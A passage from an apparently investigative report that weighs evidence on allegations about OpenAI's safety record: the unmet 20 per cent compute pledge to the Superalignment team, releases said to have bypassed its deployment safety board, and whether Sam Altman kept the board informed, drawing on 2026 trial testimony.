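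These sources were anonymous, which makes their claims harder to check. Some still worked at OpenAI and feared for their jobs. Others feared losing their vested equity, a threat OpenAI did not withdraw until two days after the article appeared. The risk they took by talking is a reason to believe them. However, OpenAI had just closed the team they were describing, and some of them may have been angry about it. They also did not tell Kahn how often OpenAI refused other teams' requests. If chips were scarce and everyone's requests failed, the refusals would be evidence of a company-wide shortage, but not much evidence of OpenAI's attitude to safety.

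In April 2026 The New Yorker published a more precise figure, citing four people who put the team's share at one to two per cent. It also reported that Murati had told Leike the pledge was never realistic. OpenAI disputed this account. Some of the four people may also have been Kahn's sources, so the two articles may draw on fewer than ten people in total.

### How much compute the pledge required

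The reported one to two per cent and the promised 20 per cent may be shares of different totals, so the gap between them may not show a breach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's compute in July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and that OpenAI promised 20 of those units, spread evenly over four years. If its total compute then tripled to 300 units a year, the promised 5 units a year would be about 1.7 per cent of the new total.

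$$\frac{20}{4} = 5 \text{ units a year} \qquad \frac{5}{100} = 5\% \qquad \frac{5}{300} \approx 1.7\%$$

After the tripling, OpenAI could give the team 1.7 per cent of its current total and be exactly on schedule. Other readings of the pledge give very different results:

| Reading of the pledge | Units due each year | Share of the July 2023 total | Share after the total triples |
|---|---|---|---|
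| 20 per cent in every year | 20 | 20% | 6.7% |
| 20 per cent spread evenly over four years | 5 | 5% | 1.7% |
| 1 per cent a year for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1, then 17 | 1%, then 17% | 0.3%, then 5.7% |

The reported share alone therefore does not prove a breach, and neither does the statement by Kahn's sources that the team got nothing close to 20 per cent of the July 2023 total. The team lasted a little over ten months, and if OpenAI was spreading the compute evenly, it would have owed only about 4 of the 20 units by then.

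The even spread, though, defends OpenAI only if its compute grew substantially while the team still existed. Five units are 2 per cent of 250 and 1 per cent of 500, so for one to two per cent of the current total to have been enough, compute must have reached between two and a half and five times its July 2023 level. If the four people were instead measuring against the July 2023 total, growth makes no difference, and the team received less than half of what an even spread would have given it.

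Other evidence bears on the pledge more directly than the share of compute delivered. A company that planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year would need a plan, and the head of the team would be the first to hear about it. Kahn's sources described no plan and no agreed way of counting the compute. That is hard to reconcile with a serious intention to deliver on any schedule, and it is consistent with the remark The New Yorker attributes to Murati. If she did tell Leike that the pledge was never realistic, her remark would be worse for OpenAI than any percentage, because it would mean that a senior executive never expected the company to keep its word. But the conversation is a reported one, OpenAI disputes the account, and no message or note recording it is public.

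OpenAI also closed the team in May 2024, with more than three of the four years left. After that, the team could not receive a large share of the compute late in the period, and OpenAI could keep the pledge only by giving the compute to other people.

### OpenAI's reading of the pledge

OpenAI gave its fullest public answer two months later. In a letter of 22 July 2024, Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, and four other U.S. senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 per cent of its computing resources to AI safety research. They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it would not, what the actual percentage would be. The senators cited the original announcement and Kahn's article but did not mention that the commitment covered only compute secured by July 2023.

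NDTV reports that Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered the following week. Kwon wrote that the company had committed at least 20 per cent of the computing resources it "had secured" to AI safety over several years, and that it was still upholding the commitment. He also wrote that the pledge was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", and not just to one team. He gave no figure in this passage for the compute that OpenAI had allocated so far. On 1 August Altman repeated the point in a post on X, which NDTV reproduces. He wrote of at least 20 per cent of "the computing resources" going to "safety efforts across the entire company", but left out the limit to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so anyone who read only the post would think the promise much larger than it was.

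Kwon was right that OpenAI had not reserved all the compute for one team, since the 2023 announcement mentioned many teams. His phrase "safety efforts" is harder to defend, because OpenAI had promised the compute for superintelligence alignment and listed its work on the safety of current products separately. If that work also counts towards the 20 per cent, OpenAI could fulfil the pledge with what it was already doing, such as testing ChatGPT and training it to refuse harmful requests, without running any experiments on controlling AI that is smarter than people.

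### The records that would settle it

OpenAI could end most of this argument by publishing a few internal records, or by letting an auditor read them:

- the total compute it had secured on 5 July 2023, including any chips it had ordered but not yet received
- its quarterly compute budgets since then, broken down by team, with the chip time that each team actually used
- the requests for extra compute from every team, with the decisions and the reasons for them
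- any written rule on which projects count towards the 20 per cent

Anyone could use the first two to replace the invented numbers in the table with real ones. The log of requests would show whether OpenAI refused the Superalignment team more often than its product teams. The written rule matters most for the period after May 2024, when whether OpenAI kept its commitment depends on what it counts as safety. The absence of such a rule would also be revealing, because OpenAI could hardly know it was keeping a commitment it couldn't measure.

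Leike's statement that his team struggled for compute is very probably true. He ran the team, several colleagues agreed with him, and OpenAI's public replies in 2024 did not deny it. But the statement is **unverifiable** under the rules used here, because the supporting documents are missing and neither he nor Kahn's sources were speaking under oath. The share of one to two per cent is **contested** because OpenAI disputes the account it comes from.

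OpenAI says it is keeping its pledge, but former insiders say it never began to. The pledge's four years run until July 2027, so on the most lenient reading OpenAI still has time to deliver. On the strictest reading, Leike's team was due 20 per cent every year, and OpenAI was in breach within months if Kahn's sources are right.

### Leike's judgement and the closed teams

Leike wrote that safety had taken a backseat to products. OpenAI could have been doing a good deal of safety work, even more than before, and still have put products first. His judgement is therefore difficult to rebut with a list of safety projects or to establish from the troubles of one team of about 25 people.

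Leike held this opinion before he resigned, when he emailed OpenAI's board. A private email to the board is stronger evidence than a public post about his resignation, because he had less of an audience to impress and the board could ask management for its side. The email is good evidence that he was sincere. However, it does not independently corroborate his claim, and research leaders in any organisation often think their field deserves more money.

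Altman and Greg Brockman replied to his posts with thanks and a statement agreeing that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work". According to Kahn, they wanted to put more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing and less on theoretical ways of making future models safe. That is a reasonable position, and it would mean the company had changed its method without caring any less about safety. But it doesn't quite fit the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had just closed. The team needed compute because its work was experimental. It ran experiments on existing models, and its announcement described a programme of training, testing and deliberately building flawed models to see whether its methods would catch them.

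There is little serious doubt that OpenAI closed these teams. In May 2024 it told the remaining Superalignment staff that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs in the company. Later that year it dissolved the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. Ebrahim, in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*, adds a third closure, that of the "mission alignment" team, citing the technology newsletter Platformer.

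A company can close a team and continue its work by moving the members to other groups. To check whether OpenAI did so, one would have to find out how many of the 25 people were still working on the control of superintelligent AI a year later. The public record does not include that information, but it does show that OpenAI repeatedly closed groups whose main concern was the long term. These closures may make it easier for more urgent work to crowd out long-term research, although OpenAI has continued to do alignment research.

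### Rosie Campbell and Joshua Achiam

Two people who had worked on safety at OpenAI gave the jury in Musk's lawsuit opposite impressions of the company. Rosie Campbell, a former member of the AGI Readiness team, testified for Musk on 7 May 2026. She spoke mainly about the company's general direction, apart from one incident involving a release in India. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) quotes her as saying that when she joined in 2021, OpenAI was "very research-focused" and people commonly talked about AGI and safety. She said it became "more like a product-focused organization" over time.

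Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site, reports that when OpenAI dissolved Campbell's team, she could have looked for another job in the company but saw none that would let her do the work she cared about. She told the jury that it would be "difficult to achieve the mission" without that kind of work. The site also dates the end of the Superalignment team to late 2024, which is about half a year too late, since Kahn had reported its closure in May.

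In cross-examination, Campbell was asked whether she understood that developing AI takes huge amounts of computing power, such as OpenAI obtained through its deals with Microsoft. She acknowledged that OpenAI had probably needed significant funding. She also agreed that commercial products required the computing power, but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". OpenAI argued in its defence that products pay for research, including safety research, and that a laboratory without them would have had no advanced models to study. This explains why OpenAI became more commercial, but it does not contradict Campbell's evidence that it did, or show how much of the new computing power went to safety.

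Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified on 13 May, the last day of evidence. He had joined as an intern in 2017, and his job is to think about how to deploy advanced AI safely and protect the world from its dangers. According to Local News Matters, he told the jury that the company was deeply committed to safety and irretrievably dedicated to its mission. He also described warning Musk at a staff meeting in 2018 that a race to build AGI would be unsafe. Musk called him a "jackass", and his colleagues later gave him a small trophy with a golden jackass and the words "Never stop being a jackass for safety".

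Musk's lawyer Alexandra Eynon then asked Achiam about his equity in OpenAI, and he confirmed that it was worth more than $10 million. That gives him a strong reason to speak well of the company, but it doesn't prove he was wrong. His story is a better guide to OpenAI in 2018, when it had about 50 or 60 employees and no significant commercial products, than to the company Leike left six years later. It also fits Campbell's account that safety used to be a constant topic at OpenAI.

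Campbell described a change over several years, while Achiam described the company's commitment as a whole, so both could be telling the truth as they saw it. Campbell's evidence is somewhat more useful for testing Leike's judgement because she addressed the balance between research and products and could point to a specific event, the closure of her own team. But the news reports of their testimony give no budgets or staff numbers from either. The trial was a poor place to look for them. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes Judge Gonzalez Rogers telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence."

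### The missing word in the tax return

Most US charities must file a yearly tax return, Form 990, that describes their mission. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, signed by Altman, described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The return for 2024, also signed by Altman, described it as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

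Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who studies the accountability of nonprofits, noticed the difference and considers it an explicit signal that OpenAI now ranks profits above the safety of its products. He also argues that it will be hard to hold the directors to account for neglecting safety if the official mission does not mention it.

In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) compared all the returns. She writes that "safely" was in every one before 2024, but the texts she reproduces contain that word only for 2022 and 2023. The returns for 2016 to 2021 referred to "safe AI technology" instead. Her broader point still holds, because the 2024 mission statement was the first not to mention safety in any form.

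The change is weak evidence for what Leike said, mainly because of its date. Altman signed the 2024 return on 17 November 2025, a few weeks after OpenAI completed its restructuring and a year and a half after Leike resigned. Kwon had also already used almost the same shorter wording in his July 2024 letter to the senators, in a sentence that went on to promise "rigorous safety protocols". Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had rephrased the mission without changing the goal, and planned to achieve it mainly by trying to build safe AGI.

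The rest of the 2024 return is another reason not to read too much into one line. OpenAI still used the phrase "safely benefits humanity" in describing the year's work. It listed grants for alignment and safety research, the new safety and security committee, two papers on red teaming (having people or software attack a model to find its weaknesses), and a method called deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of its safety rules and how to reason about them. Ebrahim himself notes that the restructuring terms include safeguards, among them a committee whose authority could extend to halting a release. He doubts that they will work well, because all but one of the directors sit on both the nonprofit's board and the board of the business it is meant to oversee.

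The return provides no evidence about the promised computing power, because it covers only the nonprofit's own spending and the computing budget belonged to the for-profit business. The nonprofit spent about $7.8 million in 2024, nearly all of it on grants.

OpenAI has continued to fund safety research since then. It announced a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK's AI Security Institute. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that companies like itself are in a "unique position" to do alignment research that requires advanced models and "significant compute". Leike's team was set up to do this kind of research, so a shortage of compute would have hurt it more than a shortage of almost anything else.

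Leike claimed that safety had lost ground to products, and the closures and Campbell's testimony support him. The evidence does show that OpenAI had not given up on safety, but Leike did not say it had. OpenAI's list of projects does not answer his claim, because it does not show how much the company was spending on products at the same time. The compute budgets would show how much went to each. Leike's claim gets no verdict because it is a judgement, and nobody disputes that OpenAI made a pledge, so the rating for the whole allegation depends on whether the company delivered the compute. The allegation is **contested**.

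## Releases said to have bypassed the deployment safety board

Former employees and directors allege that on three occasions in 2022 and 2023, somebody bypassed OpenAI's deployment safety board or misreported its decisions. Only one, Microsoft's test of a model in India, involved a release without a completed review. On the other two occasions, they say, Altman gave colleagues false information about the safety board.

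### What the safety board was for

The safety board was separate from the board of directors, which could dismiss Altman but did not review individual models. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, describes the safety board as an internal body that reviewed new models before release. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an account of Altman's firing by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who calls the safety board a joint committee with Microsoft. Both descriptions appear in accounts of the Indian test, so they evidently refer to the same body. Hagey's description fits that test better, because Microsoft could hardly have broken the rules of a committee that bound only OpenAI.

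The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) includes an email from October 2015, before OpenAI was founded, in which Altman proposed a "Safety Board" to Musk. The two of them would be its first members, and Altman called it the "'second key' for releasing anything that could be dangerous". A month later he wrote that the bylaws would require the directors' consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

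A deployment safety board is a useful check only if the people who want to release a model can't decide whether it needs review. A false statement about whether a model needs review can therefore be serious even when the model is harmless.

It is unclear how much of the 2015 plan carried over to the later safety board, or how big a change to a model had to be to need the board's approval. By May 2024 OpenAI was describing a different body, the Safety Advisory Group. A letter to Altman from Warren and Trahan, two Democrats in Congress, cites the company's statement that this group reviewed reports on what models could do and made recommendations before deployment. Evidence about the safety board in 2022 and 2023 is little help in judging how well that group works.

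### The December 2022 meeting

The New Yorker reports that at a meeting in December 2022, about three months before OpenAI released GPT-4, Altman assured the directors that a safety panel had approved a variety of the model's features. Helen Toner asked for the documentation and learned that the panel had not approved the two most controversial ones. One let users fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples to improve it at a particular task. The other deployed it as a personal assistant. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's training to refuse harmful requests, which may be why that feature was controversial.

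Hagey had published a very similar story a year earlier. In her version, Altman told the directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The numbers in the two accounts agree, since one approval out of three leaves two features unapproved. But Toner or the same few directors may have been the source for both accounts, so they may not be independent.

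The paperwork Toner asked for would settle most of this. A dated list of the safety board's decisions would show what it had approved by the day of the meeting, and the minutes might show what Altman told the directors. Neither appears to be public. These records could also rule out innocent explanations, such as that Altman confused features the safety board had discussed with features it had approved, or that he repeated what a subordinate had told him.

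Fortune (2024) quotes Toner as saying that Altman "could always come up with some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation", and that after years of this the directors who fired him could no longer believe what he told them. This is her view of his general behaviour and doesn't show what he knew in December 2022.

Altman does not seem to have responded to this claim, so there are no conflicting first-hand accounts. The claim that he misreported the approvals is **unverifiable**. It is more likely to be true than not, because it is specific and OpenAI should have the records to disprove it. Even if it is true, it does not mean that a release skipped its review, and neither account reports that OpenAI later launched the two features without approval.

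### Microsoft's test in India

The New Yorker reports that an employee pulled Tasha McCauley aside as she was leaving the December meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had been testing an OpenAI model on members of the public there before the safety board finished reviewing it. Altman had not mentioned this to the directors.

Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported in February 2023 that Microsoft had publicly tested its Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, in India the previous November, and that users had already complained about its erratic behaviour in long conversations. According to Fortune (2023), a user named Gupta complained that Sydney "became rude" after a comparison with a robot called Sofia.

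Most people first heard of Sydney in February 2023, when Microsoft launched the new Bing more widely and the chatbot's strange conversations made the news. Semafor quotes a Microsoft executive's claim that earlier tests had produced "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. A company spokesperson told Semafor that Microsoft had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models".

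Daniel Kokotajlo turned the episode into a safety allegation in June 2024, when he and other insiders spoke to The New York Times. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, his only specific complaint in the article concerned Bing. He said some of his colleagues thought Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into the search engine before testing it properly. Microsoft denied it. At that point the public had a second-hand report and a denial from the company that had run the test, so a reader could reasonably have sided with Microsoft.

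Kokotajlo and William Saunders raised the matter again in a letter that August. Tech.co's *Half of OpenAI's Safety Team Quit as Concerns Over AGI Mount* lists the premature deployment of GPT-4 among the letter's complaints. The letter added no new witness to the test.

Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) reports that Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told The New York Times that the Indian tests did not involve GPT-4, but that the company later confirmed they did. Kokotajlo's colleagues had therefore been right about the model. Madhyamam places the confirmation after The New Yorker's April 2026 article, but it may have come much earlier, soon after the denial.

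### GPT-4 in Bing or an early ChatGPT

The published accounts describe the model in several ways.

| Date | Who | Model in the Indian test |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Microsoft, to Semafor | "Earlier models", in tests that began in late 2020 |
| June 2024 | Kokotajlo, on what colleagues believed | A new version of GPT-4, in Bing |
| June 2024 | Frank Shaw, for Microsoft | Not GPT-4 |
| 2025 | Hagey | GPT-4, before its release |
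| April 2026 | The New Yorker | An early version of ChatGPT |
| April 2026 or earlier | Microsoft, correcting its denial | GPT-4, in Bing |
| May 2026 | Rosie Campbell, under oath | A version of GPT-4, in Bing |

The release was almost certainly an early version of GPT-4 running inside Bing. Microsoft's admission is the best evidence, and Campbell's testimony is consistent with it. The dates also fit, since GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. The New Yorker's reference to ChatGPT is probably a loose description of the same test, because ChatGPT is OpenAI's own chatbot, while GPT-4 is a model that can run inside any chatbot.

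Microsoft's February 2023 statement could also be true but incomplete. The company may have run its chat feature on older models for two years and then given some users GPT-4 in 2022. If so, the later denial would be easier to explain as a mistake, and nobody could tell from the public record which model produced the rude replies to Gupta.

In March 2023, Microsoft announced that the new Bing had been running on GPT-4 for five weeks, as Fortune (2023) reported. That period goes back only to the wider launch in early February, so the announcement neither confirms nor rules out an earlier test in India.

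### The missing review in India

*Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports the clearest account of the review, Campbell's testimony that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the deployment safety board had evaluated it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told The New Yorker about a release that had not completed a review, saying "it just was kind of completely ignored". He could have meant the review requirement or the incident itself.

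Neither Campbell nor Hilton is known to have sat on the safety board, and a record of its decisions would be better evidence than their memories. But both worked at OpenAI at the time, and there is no sign that either relied on the other. Campbell testified under oath and OpenAI's lawyers cross-examined her, but the reports of her testimony do not mention any challenge on this point.

In a later article based on Hagey's reporting, Windows Central writes that OpenAI's lead counsel "refuted the allegations", without making clear which ones. This is probably a garbled version of Hagey's account of OpenAI's top lawyer contradicting Altman about GPT-4 Turbo, rather than the denial it looks like.

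The claim that Microsoft released GPT-4 in India before the safety board had reviewed it is **confirmed**.

It is much less clear who at OpenAI allowed the test. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against it and that its leaders did not know about it at the time. Both could be true if junior staff gave the advice, but the detail about the advice may come from a different story. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* describes a warning from OpenAI about putting its unreleased GPT-4 into Bing's chatbot, and does not connect it with India. The blogger thezvi, however, writes in *OpenAI #12* that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test. There is no public evidence that Altman approved the test or that OpenAI tried to stop it.

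People who agree on the facts disagree about how much the lapse mattered. Campbell told the jury that the model itself did not present a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", with safety processes that people reliably followed. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, made the same point, saying that "what matters is the process issue".

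thezvi thinks the test may have done lasting harm. In this argument, text about Sydney's behaviour entered the data that companies use to train new models, so the release could have permanently affected later AI systems. The mechanism is possible, but hardly anyone outside India noticed the November test. The launch in February 2023 produced far more writing about Sydney, and most of any such effect would have come from that. Campbell's more modest argument is stronger, because it doesn't need the model to have hurt anyone.

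### Murati, Kwon and GPT-4 Turbo

In 2023 OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, gave a video deposition that the jury in Musk's lawsuit watched on 6 May 2026. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that she testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

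*Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* notes that the model's name comes from The New Yorker. The name has other support, since a lawyer for OpenAI called the same episode "the Turbo matter" during Ilya Sutskever's deposition in October 2025.

Murati had checked Altman's statement with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel. She testified that there was a "misalignment" between what the two men were saying. The New Yorker has published Kwon's Slack reply to her: "ugh . . . confused where sam got that impression". Altman's statement may also exist in writing. Al-Sibai, in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, draws on Hagey's book to describe a Slack screenshot in which Altman claimed that a lawyer had told him a ChatGPT product needed no safety review.

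#### Whether the statement was false

Kwon wrote his message at the time, as head of the legal department, whose opinion Altman had cited. An OpenAI representative told The New Yorker that the matter was "not a big deal", which is not a denial that Kwon sent the message. Murati's sworn account agrees with Kwon's message. Another lawyer in the department could have told Altman that no review was needed, but OpenAI does not seem to have suggested that anyone did. Altman's statement about the legal department is **confirmed** to have been false.

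Sutskever doesn't count as another witness to this. He included the episode in a memo to the directors, under a heading that accused Altman of lying to Murati, but he testified that all the screenshots in that part came from her. He had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

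#### Whether Altman knew it was false

Kwon wrote that Altman had got an "impression", a word people use to describe a misunderstanding, though Kwon may have chosen it only to be polite about his boss. Murati answered "No", telling the court that the statement was untrue as she understood it, but she could not know what Altman believed when he made it. Altman might have misunderstood a casual remark, or heard what he hoped to hear.

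Messages between Altman and the legal department from the preceding days would help a great deal in judging whether he made an honest mistake. A mistake would be plausible if a lawyer had written something ambiguous about reviews. If nobody in the department had discussed the subject with him, his statement would be hard to explain except as an invention.

The December 2022 meeting offers some support for the harsher reading. On both occasions Altman reportedly made a product sound closer to clearance than it was. Suppose that an honest mistake about safety reviews is equally likely to make a product sound closer to clearance or further from it. Two honest mistakes would then both favour the launch one time in four:

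$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{4}$$

Deliberate misstatements would nearly always favour the launch, so the pattern would be about four times as likely if Altman was lying than if he was honestly mistaken. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who collected these examples wanted evidence against him and had no reason to record an occasion when he wrongly told someone that a review was necessary. An executive keen to launch may also make honest mistakes that favour launching. The December episode is also unverified.

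The rest of Murati's testimony describes a habit but doesn't show whether it was deliberate. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She now runs a competing AI company, which gives her a reason to damage OpenAI. But hurting Altman doesn't seem to have been her only aim, since she also testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully.

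Altman took the stand the following week. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo began by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied. When Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman said he had heard people say that. According to Tech Brew, Molo also raised Murati's testimony, and Altman's lawyers later filed a brief accusing Molo of parading unsubstantiated material.

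None of this answers the allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, and Altman does not appear to have answered it in public. Saying that he is trustworthy in general does not deny a specific lie, so the claim that he knowingly misled Murati is **unverifiable** rather than contested. The evidence is consistent with either carelessness or dishonesty.

#### Whether OpenAI skipped the review

Murati testified that, to be safe, she made sure the model went through the safety board. The next day, Piedmont Exedra reports, Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, and asked Schizer what a nonprofit's directors should make of that. Schizer answered that they could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. As an expert witness, he was relying on the facts Molo gave him, which conflicted with the testimony from Murati that the jury had just watched.

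thezvi had also written in 2025 of a decision not to take the model through the safety board. That was before Murati's account became public, and probably followed from the natural assumption that Altman had got his way.

The claim that GPT-4 Turbo skipped its review is probably false, but the evidence against it is one person's sworn account, which reflects well on her. That is not quite enough to call the claim "refuted", so on the public record it is **unverifiable**. The safety board's file on the model would settle the question and show whether the review was thorough or a formality.

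#### "Not a big deal"

Murati told the lawyers that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related". She had wanted him to lead clearly and not undermine her in a difficult job. She did not say that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous, so people who cite her testimony as proof that Altman exposed the public to an unsafe model overstate it.

There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's view of the episode. GPT-4 Turbo was a new version of a model already on sale, Murati corrected the mistake before the release, and no one has reported any harm from it. Even the blogger thezvi, who thinks Altman deserved to be fired, wrote that skipping the review would have been "not crazy". thezvi objects to the false report of what the lawyer had said.

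That objection is hard to answer. The safety board reviewed the model because Murati happened to ask Kwon. Had she taken the chief executive at his word, as most employees would, the board might never have seen it. This was a management problem, as she said, but it was also a weakness in the safety process, because the person most eager to launch could avoid the review by saying that someone else had already agreed. The second key that Altman described to Musk in 2015 would have been meant to prevent that.

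Former employees alleged in 2024 that more than one release went ahead without the safety board's approval. Public evidence confirms only one, the test Microsoft carried out in India, so the allegation is **partly confirmed**.

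## Whether OpenAI's board was kept informed

Helen Toner gave her fullest public account of Altman's dismissal on a TED podcast in late May 2024. She said he had withheld information from OpenAI's directors for years, and *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she also accused him of "outright lying". In her best-known example, quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2024), she said, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." She added that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information, including about safety reviews.

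Toner had made the same complaint in vaguer terms months earlier. Fortune (2023) quotes a post she wrote after leaving the board, saying the decision "was about the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and not about slowing OpenAI down. She therefore did not invent the complaint for the podcast, though her earlier statement was too general for outsiders to check.

### What a director could see

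Toner, an expert on AI policy, was a director of OpenAI but never an employee. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, but those from outside the company depended largely on what he and his staff told them. Toner's account is therefore excellent evidence of what she was told, but much weaker evidence of what happened in the office or why she wasn't told something.

Toner also could not know everything her fellow directors had been told. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were executives as well as directors, so they would have known about ChatGPT. When Toner says that "the board" had no notice of it, she can only mean the outside directors, and Altman might have told one of them about the launch in private.

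Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked Sutskever about Toner's distance from the company at his deposition in October 2025. Sutskever said he had seldom dealt with Toner in 2023 before they discussed Altman. He believed she lived in Washington at least part of the time, and he didn't think she came to every meeting in person. That makes Toner a poor judge of daily life at OpenAI, but it doesn't weaken her complaint, because a director who lives across the country depends even more on the chief executive for information.

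Eddy also asked about possible bias. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, a competitor. He thought this was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point he discussed removing her with Altman and supported it. He also recalled that in the days after the firing she was the director most in favour of a proposed merger with Anthropic, though he didn't know which side had suggested it.

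Toner may therefore have resented Altman before she voted to dismiss him, and losing her own seat gave her another reason to. This is a reason to be cautious about her account of his motives. Any resentment matters less to her claim that she read about ChatGPT on Twitter, which is a simple fact about her own experience that the other directors could have contradicted.

### ChatGPT

Toner repeated the claim under oath in a video deposition that the jury in Musk's lawsuit watched on 6 May 2026. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) report in The Verge that she learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". She had concluded from this that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee the company. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*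 (2026) describes the launch as her vivid example of a broader pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight.

Shivon Zilis, who left the board in 2023, testified in person the same day. She said that she and the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" that the launch had happened "without any semblance of board communication". This was the first concern about Altman that she raised inside the company.

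Zilis is not a neutral witness, since Musk is the father of her children and his lawyers represented her. Robertson and colleagues noticed that her answers often differed slightly from those in her deposition. When she said she now recalled messages she had earlier forgotten, Eddy replied that her "long-lost memories have since been recovered". But her evidence did not always suit Musk. Lopatto (2026), in *Musk's biggest loyalist became his biggest liability*, thought that Zilis's notes might be the most important evidence the trial had produced. Altman testified that he thought highly of her and had valued her advice (Lopatto and Field, 2026).

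Toner and Zilis sat on the same board, but each knew firsthand whether she had received notice, so their accounts are independent on this point. Zilis had known Toner's version for two years when she testified. That may have influenced her wording, but it is unlikely to have created her memory of being left out.

An email to the directors dated before the launch, or a slide about ChatGPT in the papers for a board meeting, would contradict both witnesses. Neither appears to have surfaced. Finding nothing in trial exhibits usually proves little, but OpenAI held its own records and had every reason to search them, since a single email could have embarrassed two hostile witnesses in front of the jury. Neither Altman nor Brockman seems to have said that the outside directors knew in advance. The claim that OpenAI launched ChatGPT without telling them is **confirmed**.

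It is unclear whether Altman deliberately kept the board uninformed. BNN Bloomberg describes a fairly quiet launch in which OpenAI simply introduced ChatGPT as a model that "interacts in a conversational way". Chief executives don't normally ask directors to approve every product. If Altman saw ChatGPT as a small experiment, he might not have thought to tell the board, and hardly anyone foresaw how popular it would become.

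That is a reasonable defence of his silence before the launch. It is less persuasive as an account of how he treated the board in general, since both women say directors had expected to hear about something like this. Zilis says she complained at the time. If she did so in writing, the complaint could show what she thought Altman owed the directors before anyone was arguing about his dismissal.

### The Startup Fund

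OpenAI launched its Startup Fund at the end of 2021 with $175 million from investors including Microsoft. By the spring of 2024 it had more than $325 million in gross assets, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*. Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024) reports that OpenAI marketed the fund much like a company's own investment arm, but Altman had raised the money from outside investors and made the investment decisions.

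A filing with the SEC on 29 March 2024 recorded that Altman no longer owned or controlled the fund. Ian Hathaway, who had helped to manage it since 2021, took over. The filing came two months before Toner's podcast, so OpenAI was not reacting to her. It is strong evidence for the half of her claim that says Altman owned the fund, and OpenAI has accepted in its own explanations that he legally controlled it. This half of the claim is **confirmed**.

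Altman's ownership of the fund did not necessarily mean that he profited from it. He was the general partner, who runs an investment fund while the limited partners supply most of the money. A general partner usually earns a share of the gains, but OpenAI said that Altman had no such arrangement. Quartz quotes OpenAI's statement that the structure was temporary and "involved no personal investment or financial interest from Sam". Altman testified in 2026 that he had never received any money from the fund.

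OpenAI and Altman have given different reasons for his control of the fund. In 2024 the company said he controlled it only to get it running as quickly as possible. At trial Altman said he was the only executive without OpenAI equity, and that putting anyone else in the role would have caused "adverse tax consequences". Both reasons can be true, because avoiding a tax problem is one way to set up a fund quickly. But the "temporary" arrangement lasted more than two years, a long time for a director not to know about it.

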